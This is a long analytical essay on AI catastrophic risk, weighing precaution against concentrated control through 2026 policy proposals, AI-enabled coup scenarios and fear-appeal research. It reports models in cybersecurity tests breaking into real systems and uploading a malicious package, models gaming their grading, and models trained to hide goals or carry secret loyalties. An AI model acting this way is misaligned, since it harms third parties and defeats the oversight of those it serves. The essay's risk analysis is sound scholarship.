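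If tiny probabilities count, however, anyone could block any project by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Price accepts the general point and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He thinks the objection has little force for AI, because many leading scientists consider disaster far from improbable. His answer depends heavily on those estimates, which are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and he acknowledges that other eminent researchers disagree.

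Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets a different standard. Without discussing Price, he writes that the level of international concern about existential risk from AI needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and he finds one of the two leading arguments inadequate. According to that argument, power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it, and some will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently.

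Thorstad objects that this conflates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Each can be true without the next. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case for catastrophe needs AI systems that lack such scruples almost entirely. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, because its designers did not want it to have that goal, but it would hardly threaten anyone.

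He also examines a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent receives rewards for the states it reaches, and shutdown is a single state it can never leave. For example, an agent might choose between shutting down and entering a room with three other states, where it can stay in whichever has the highest reward. If the highest reward is equally likely to belong to any of the four states, the agent will choose the room three times out of four. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result, that under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer.

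Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts what it implies for real systems, because developers do not assign goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a street crossing than to help her, but a decently brought-up person is still unlikely to attack her. He adds that designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. The same reasoning would then predict that most agents choose to count sheep. He argues that if this prediction seems absurd, counting options is a poor guide to what an intelligent system will do.

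Price and Thorstad disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad shows that some arguments for danger fail, but not that AI is safe, so by Price's standard the concern survives. By Thorstad's standard, people who raise the concern must justify the summits, legislation and hundreds of millions of dollars it already attracts. Neither man addresses the other's strongest point. Price asks people to take the risk seriously but proposes no new powers, so his low standard of proof can justify research and testing more easily than prison sentences. Thorstad criticizes arguments about machines that seek power for themselves and does not address the danger of people using AI to build weapons.

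Another difficulty with precaution is that success removes the evidence that it was needed, as in Taleb's story of the cockpit doors. If NASA had waited for warmer weather and the flight had been safe, the engineers' warning would have looked like a false alarm, even if they were right about the cold. They could still have defended it by pointing to the seals from earlier flights, some of which had come back damaged, with particularly bad damage after a cold launch a year before. Near misses like these matter because they provide evidence of a danger without a disaster.

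### The evidence in 2026

AI had near misses of its own in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code for their own projects. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

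The finding is based on more than one company's account. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

These incidents weaken part of Thorstad's case. To show that language models understand what people want, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a direct question is weak evidence of how it will behave during a long task, and the models in the 2026 tests carried on despite signs that their targets were real. However, they were doing roughly what the testers had asked, and the testers had told them the setting was safe. None tried to gain lasting control over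 anything. The incidents show that capable models can cross a boundary without detecting it or giving it enough weight, and that companies can fail to contain them. The claim that such failures would lead to the disempowerment of humanity still needs an argument.

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. That would fit the recklessness Anthropic found, since training a model to finish tasks does little to make it consider whether it should. Still, "a high risk" is an expert's judgement, with no probability that anyone could later check.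 It carries weight because Christiano knows the training methods well, and under Price's rule it would deserve attention even from people who think him too pessimistic.

Another concern is the speed of AI research itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September, partly because he had observed AI advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. If AI systems come to do most AI research, people may have less time to notice a dangerous ability before the next model arrives. The requests for power made in 2026 focus on this problem.

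### What the warnings ask for

The mildest request is in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories say that companies and countries face too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

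The statement calls for a way to slow or stop AI development but names no agency to hold that power, no time limit and no check on its use. That vagueness probably helped people with different views to sign, but it leaves the hardest questions unanswered. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, commented that future AI would require "unprecedented measures" that would work only internationally, and that implementing them badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

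Amodei's plan of November 2026 is much more specific. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. He opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He proposes that Congress pass a law with five elements:

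- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security.
- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier lab with roughly the access of an employee.
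- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
- The government would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, it would block new models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

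The main power would be the federal government's ability to stop a company from training, internally using or selling a model if it found "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". None of the five elements is a sunset clause. The waiting period has a suggested starting length, but a qualified agency could extend it substantially at its discretion.

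Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that any process could eliminate contested judgement calls, because the science of AI risk assessment is so primitive (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Even if a procedure forces officials to publish their reasons, they must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Lifland supports the blocking power anyway, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

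Amodei also wants to keep other sources of control. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Keeping liability answers part of David Sacks's objection that the companies wanted an approval process in place of liability. Both provisions restrain companies, but not a federal agency that uses its blocking power badly.

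Lifland thinks the plan is too weak. He estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an international agreement to slow down. His objection follows from Bostrom's point about states, since an American agency that can restrain American labs has no authority over a rival government's project.

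In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than Amodei. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced system, and get its final approval before releasing one to the public.

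The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. Because matching human performance is enough, the ban would include what most researchers call AGI, and a strict official might apply it to models already on sale. According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Taken literally, the deception criterion would cover many current chatbots.

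The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two call the "corporate death penalty". The pause would last until the rules were ready, so a slow department would prolong it. An advisory board of experts would give the department independent advice, but the board would be a weak check because the department could ignore it. The department would also answer to Congress and the courts, as other federal departments do.

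Casar defended mandatory rules by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's two sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

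In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" that required "immediate and bold action". A senator cannot declare an emergency, so the phrase had no legal effect, and he used it to urge Congress to pass ordinary legislation. Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that he pointed to recent outages in banking, air travel and email, which he said might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns. The Trump administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. They are therefore poor evidence for his main fear, that AI could escape human control. He relied on statements by scientists and company leaders to support that fear.

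Sanders admitted that he was no expert and that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". This is Price's principle in everyday language. It is a good reason for Congress to listen to the experts, but a weaker reason to choose a permanent ban over Amodei's tests and waiting periods, because a legislator who wants to be safe also has to consider what a government might do with the power to decide which machines people may build.

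## The view that control should stay dispersed even if the danger is real

Some researchers accept that AI could do enormous harm but do not want one agency or a few companies to control it. They have two reasons, and a person can accept either without the other. First, they think a society that can absorb attacks and accidents is safer than one that relies on keeping dangerous tools in trusted hands. Second, they think concentrated control over a very powerful technology could itself end in catastrophe.

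### Restriction and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the practical case for dispersed control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people kept control of them. They call restriction non-proliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls on chips or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They contrast this with resilience, a society's capacity to suffer a shock and keep working. Resilience requires preparing before harm occurs, both to make it less likely and to limit the damage.

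Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model that nobody can misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employee may ask a model to collect public information about the staff and then to write a persuasive email. Each request looks like ordinary marketing work, and a model strict enough to refuse it would be useless to honest customers. Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and well-trained staff can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

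They also consider restriction brittle. If a model leaks or somebody finds a cheaper way to train one, a society that has relied on restriction has little else to protect it. When everyone depends on the same few models, one flaw exposes everyone, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes nuclear controls workable. As training becomes cheaper, a government would have to watch more people to keep the restriction effective.

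A later essay by the same two researchers, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), gives more detail on what to do instead. Between them, the two essays propose or praise measures such as these:

- Against cyberattacks, security teams would use AI to attack and then repair the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. Rewards for reporting flaws would cover more than technology companies' products.
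- Against biological weapons, suppliers would screen orders for synthetic biology, authorities would track dangerous materials, and trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in these defences.
- In finance, regulators responded to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast.
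- Governments would set up early warning systems, require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers and independent researchers.

Most of these proposals would be useful even if AI proved less dangerous than people fear, since criminals and terrorists also attack without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their other proposals are a gamble. Open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one would make society more resilient to ordinary misuse, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

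They do not reject every restriction. In the 2026 essay, they say that the more extraordinary a measure is, the better the justification it needs. A measure is extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. Amodei's proposed power to block a model would act before any harm, but Congress would have to create it by ordinary legislation. Whether it would burden people who are not responsible depends on the danger. A company is not the culprit when a terrorist misuses its model, but it is responsible if it loses control of the model.

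Resilience has its own practical weakness because it requires many separate bodies to act. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, and that an order to a handful of companies is easier to issue and more satisfying. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) also warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Even if resilience would protect a hospital better than restriction, the hospital remains exposed until one of them is in place.

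In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation called STABL. They want a broad set of defences, not only training models to behave well, and call resilience the most neglected. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right about availability, restriction can buy time but cannot be the main defence. The new statement gives more weight to the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of sudden take-off and saw no need to plan for them, whereas STABL will test for early signs. In STABL's first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents.

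### How AI could replace a ruler's helpers

The case against concentration does not depend on resilience working. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator, they begin, needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

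Sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader do without the cooperation of soldiers, civil servants and workers. An army that fears a rival might rush to replace soldiers with autonomous robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, could plausibly insist on the robots' obedience, and designers might never settle what a robot should do when an order is illegal. A few battalions have been enough for past coups, so the army would not have to be fully automated. Loyal AI systems in the civil service could help with surveillance and censorship. After a coup, strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the coup's supporters.

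The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. An army might buy these systems without knowing whom they served. Inspectors would struggle to find the loyalty if the company's AI was much better than theirs. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them, though in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover.

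Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Rising costs may leave only a few frontier labs, and security concerns may lead a government to merge them. Within each lab, AI may replace the staff who would otherwise have seen what was happening.

One of their fictional scenarios shows how a warning about national security could start this process. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development under a single authority. Its director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make every later system secretly loyal to him. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, the director has combat robots surround the White House. In another, a head of state uses AI to carry out a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.

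These scenarios require AI that surpasses the best human experts in several fields, and most also require armies to trust it with weapons. At each stage, a legislature, a court or an engineer might object in time. Still, an AI system that perfectly obeyed one person would be enough to create this danger, so progress in making models obedient could increase it while reducing the risk of losing control of them.

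Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person direct enough military systems to stage a coup. It also wants auditors to check models for secret loyalties, and labs to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Much of this needs an active government. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single central AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. That exception could apply to the danger Bostrom describes, in which many people could use a technology to destroy civilisation.

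Their argument also applies more strongly to an agency that runs the only lab, and so controls its capabilities, than to a regulator that can stop any of several competing labs. Amodei's plan and the bill by Sanders and Casar would mostly create veto powers, which pose less risk of a coup. The risk would grow if the rules were so expensive to follow that only one lab survived.

### Harms that build up

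Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning a coup. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) starts from a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow and no AI has insatiable goals. It then considers three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that together these will do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and that the total damage could permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

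The harms make each other worse mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes it harder for the state to act. Cyberattacks use up money and attention. The WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. People who can afford private hospitals have less reason to fix the public ones, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what needs fixing.

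Bales describes three ways this could end in lasting catastrophe. First, power could become extremely concentrated, as the people with the best access to AI gain more power and use surveillance and autonomous armies to keep it. Second, people could gradually hand over decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests, until nobody is in control. Third, AI could take over. Concentration would make this easier, because a system working for a dominant government or company would already have a great deal of power and could seize more in a single strike. Bales mentions a similar explanation for why the Spanish conquered parts of South America, where power was concentrated, more easily than North America, where it was diffuse.

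He suggests that efforts to reduce the danger might focus on the concentration of power, but claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately emphasises how things could go wrong and sets aside benefits such as better cyber defence. His model does not support weak government, since the harms multiply partly because the state cannot act.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of danger accumulative, as opposed to a decisive event such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. In her scenario for 2035, deepfakes manipulate elections, criminals break into household devices, and governments of every kind adopt mass surveillance, often in the name of national security. Citizens censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Society might once have recovered from this,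 but now it collapses. The scenario is invented and cannot show how likely such a collapse is. But it does suggest that a surveillance system built to prevent one decisive disaster could be one of the harms that accumulate, a cost that people can overlook when warned about that disaster.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Experts may know best how likely a disaster is, but that knowledge does not settle how much risk other people should bear in return for the benefits. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this argument about their own field, the study of existential risk, in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's most influential work rested on a moral outlook unrepresentative of humanity, and that this outlook had shaped its definition of catastrophe. If failing to reach a vast, technologically advanced future counts as a catastrophe alongside extinction, drastic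 measures to secure that future look reasonable, even to people who would never have chosen the goal. They wanted the public to have a say in the field's policy recommendations, and warned that its assumptions were open to securitisation and misuse.

The physicist Adrian Kent made a similar complaint about particle colliders in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). Physicists had assessed whether a collider could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Kent objected that the people in charge of such machines chose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists applied their own criteria for acceptable risk. Those criteria, even if sincere, might differ from those of the public or of risk specialists.

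Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, find a better model in Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. He recommended a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life, but he thought society should make the final decision. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no public process has set such a limit for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations apply their own. In their view, warnings of existential risk and talk of an arms race with China have given these groups an excuse to lower the safety standards for military AI.

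Democratic control does not guarantee dispersed control. A legislature could hear all the evidence, debate it in public and vote for a permanent ban on superintelligence, with a powerful department to enforce it. The argument does rule out a lab or a security agency setting the limit for everyone else.

### Whether defences can keep up

Supporters of centralized power can reply that some dangers will spread faster than thousands of separate defenders can respond. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since an attacker does not have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before using a new tool. When self-spreading malware first appeared, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

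Wide access also creates more potential attackers, which may help people who want to seize power. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, predicts that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos models will reach rival labs and eventually open models. A small group could then disrupt important networks at a critical moment with fewer accomplices and less expertise. Dispersal would prevent coups that depend on exclusive access to AI but make some others easier.

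Kapoor and Narayanan answer with the history of automated tools that search software for flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them, yet they became central to defence. Defenders can examine their own systems more closely than outsiders can, and they can fix the flaws they find. The precedent is less helpful for biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new disease that quickly. Defences against engineered diseases therefore have to work mostly before the attack, while someone is still trying to obtain materials, equipment and skills.

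How good a defence has to be depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and defenders stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. A country would suffer but recover if each of those ten attacks shut down a hospital's computers for a week, whereas it would be a disaster if each started a pandemic.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap persists, defenders have roughly half a year between the first appearance of a dangerous hacking ability and the day anyone can download it. A large software company can fix a lot in that time, but a small hospital with old equipment probably cannot. Restriction and resilience can work together. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave selected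 organisations early access to a Mythos model so that they could find flaws in their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call this effort important but insufficient.

Dispersed control is the safer choice only if AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, repairs reach weak targets before attackers do, and society can recover from the attacks that succeed. The case for central restriction is stronger if a single successful attack would do irreparable harm and defences would take years to build, provided a government can keep the capability from spreading for that long. Hacking may meet the conditions for dispersal, at least for well-funded targets. For biological weapons, much depends on whether laboratory skill remains a barrier once AI can give expert advice.

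It is harder to say whether loss of control favours dispersed or concentrated power, because the danger begins inside a lab, before the public has access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch a reckless system in low-stakes trials before they trust it with anything important. In the break-ins of 2026, however, models reached real companies' systems during testing. Stronger defences at those companies might have kept the models out, but only someone with authority over the lab could have stopped the test.

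Restriction also requires that the people who control access do not exploit it. If a government withheld the strongest models from the public to prevent a pandemic, only a few officials and executives could use them, which is the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The government would need to set up independent audits and divide command over military AI before the restrictions began, because people who already had exclusive access could block those checks.

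## Whether frightening messages make people accept concentrated control

Peter Thiel's case against global AI governance depends on the psychological claim that people who are frightened enough will accept a ruler they would otherwise refuse. Securitisation also needs an audience that agrees. Researchers have tested parts of the psychological claim, mostly for disease and terrorism and more recently for AI.

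Four things have to happen before a warning produces lasting public support for concentrated control:

- The message makes people think the danger is greater.
- People who think the danger is greater become keener on action against it.
- Their support extends to action that puts power in a few hands with weak checks, and not only to safety tests or better information.
- Their support lasts after the fright has worn off.

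Some people drop out at each step. If a warning alarmed half its audience, half of those people came to favour action, and half of that group accepted concentrated control, only one listener in eight would accept it. Most studies test one or two of the steps, so a strong result for one step is little evidence about the others.

### What makes a fear appeal work

The best-known theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* explains that people first judge how severe a danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious enough, they consider efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it. If they think they can act, they do so. Otherwise, they try to reduce their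 fear instead of the danger, for example by telling themselves that they can text safely at the wheel.

Witte's model implies that a warning of extinction will often fail if it offers no remedy. Ordinary people cannot inspect a data centre, so a message that only describes machines escaping human control leaves them with nothing to do except dismiss it or worry. A speaker who adds that a new agency could stop those machines supplies a remedy, so the request for power may be part of what makes the warning persuasive. The model is mainly about personal health choices, though, and political choices may work differently.

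Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this and other theories in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis that pooled results from earlier studies, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile.

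In the 71 samples where researchers also asked people how afraid they felt, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. Frightening people seems to be much easier than changing what they think or do.

Frightening messages worked better when they told people that the recommended action was possible and effective, as Witte's model predicts. Messages that didn't say this had weaker effects but did not backfire. Fear also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits such as exercise. Signing a petition is a one-time action, so fear may help a political campaign more than a diet campaign.

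Highly frightening messages were no more persuasive on average than moderately frightening ones. Across 21 comparisons, the average difference was −0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. This estimate is imprecise, but it does not support the idea that a warning of human extinction will persuade more people than a warning of a banking collapse.

Some researchers are more sceptical than Tannenbaum and colleagues, arguing that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes this dispute. Much of the evidence also concerns what people say rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found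 that adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

In a 2002 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term probability neglect for another way fear could distort judgement, in which people tend to focus on how bad an emotionally charged outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the penalty was losing $20, the same change in the odds raised the typical payment from $1 to $18.

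If people react to AI in this way, a remote chance of catastrophe could win almost as much support for drastic measures as a likely one. Huw Price's rule lets people ignore a disaster that is improbable enough, but someone who neglects probability would not ignore even that one. *Support for misinformation regulation on social media* reports a similar pattern in a two-wave survey of Germans during the pandemic. People's support for regulation depended on how harmful they thought misinformation was, not on how much of it they thought there was. The parallel is loose, because the amount of misinformation is not the same as the probability of a disaster.

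### Whether AI warnings make people more worried

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about AI change how dangerous people think it is. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

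The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, although critics say such warnings distract from them. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the third experiment. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, such as bias and job losses, than extinction, even after reading that it might kill everyone. The second experiment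 also measured support for AI governance, which would have tested whether alarm leads people to want action, but the article includes no result for this measure.

### Whether worried people want action

Most people already want governments or companies to control AI more tightly. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for regulation was strong in all seven countries and higher among people who considered AI a serious risk. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference.

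Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals. To measure how much each feature affected people's choices, they randomly varied whether the proposals put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

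An American survey from mid-2023 found an even closer link between worry about AI and support for drastic measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 adults, controlling for age, income, politics, trust and other factors. People one standard deviation higher in perceived risk scored, on average, 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI down and 0.59 higher in support for bans, including a worldwide ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans.

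Neither survey proves that fear caused the support. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposals at random, but not how dangerous people thought AI was. Someone who already wants to restrain technology companies may find warnings about AI easier to believe, so the support may have come before the fear. A general dislike of new technology could also produce both fear and support. The questions overlap too, because a person who agrees that AI may harm future generations has nearly agreed that somebody should do something about it. To show that fear is the cause, researchers have to change how afraid people are, or find an outside event that does, and then see whether support also changes.

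### Fear and civil liberties in the pandemic

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries during the coronavirus pandemic. Most came from a weekly survey in 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021, and the rest from a more detailed survey of 13,352 people in seven countries in spring 2020. Participants said how worried they were about people's health and hospital capacity, and whether they would give up various rights during such a crisis. Early in the pandemic, 77% were willing to sacrifice civil liberties, with the highest share in China and the lowest in Japan.

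Alsan and colleagues used two sources of worry that people had not chosen for themselves. One was the number of local deaths from Covid in a given week, which can frighten people whatever their politics. The other was a randomised experiment in the detailed survey, which they ran in every country except China. Half the participants saw pages that explained how fast an infection can spread, showed photographs of overwhelmed hospitals and described how distancing could keep the number of patients manageable. The researchers then divided the change in willingness to give up rights by the change in worry. This gives the effect of one additional standard deviation of worry, in percentage points:

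| What people would accept in a crisis | Estimate from local deaths | Estimate from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up their own rights and freedoms | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Government access to personal data | 12.9 | 20.3 |
| Government control of the media | 17.4 | 21.1 |
| Suspending democratic procedures and giving the leader more power | 22.9 | 13.8 |

The two methods produce broadly similar results, although the experimental estimate for suspending democratic procedures narrowly misses statistical significance. Worry therefore raised support both for protection against the disease and for measures that would weaken checks on a government.

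Alsan and colleagues also compare the effect of worry with the gap between the average Chinese and the average American citizen in willingness to give up civil liberties. One standard deviation more worry raised willingness by 68–83% of that gap. On an index of willingness to give up rights in general, Chinese participants scored 0.512 standard deviations higher than Americans, and the extra worry raised scores by 0.348, or 68% of the gap. For privacy, the gap was 0.778 and the effect was 0.647, or 83%. The comparison shows that the effect is large, but not that fear explains why Chinese and American answers differ.

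A single message had a much smaller effect. The pages about the pandemic raised worry by only 0.128 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the effect of a full standard deviation gives a rise of about two percentage points in willingness to give up one's own rights, and a shift on the general index equal to about 9% of the gap between China and the United States. The 68–83% figure describes what might happen if people became far more frightened, as they could during a real epidemic, but a politician's speech about AI is more like a single message.

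Some questions in the detailed survey asked almost directly about concentrated control. A one-standard-deviation increase in worry raised approval of a strong leader "who does not have to bother with Congress and elections" by 0.66 points on a four-point scale, and approval of letting experts make decisions instead of the government by 0.75 points. People's opinion of democracy as a political system did not change significantly, so many of them may have seen rule by a strong leader or experts as an emergency measure.

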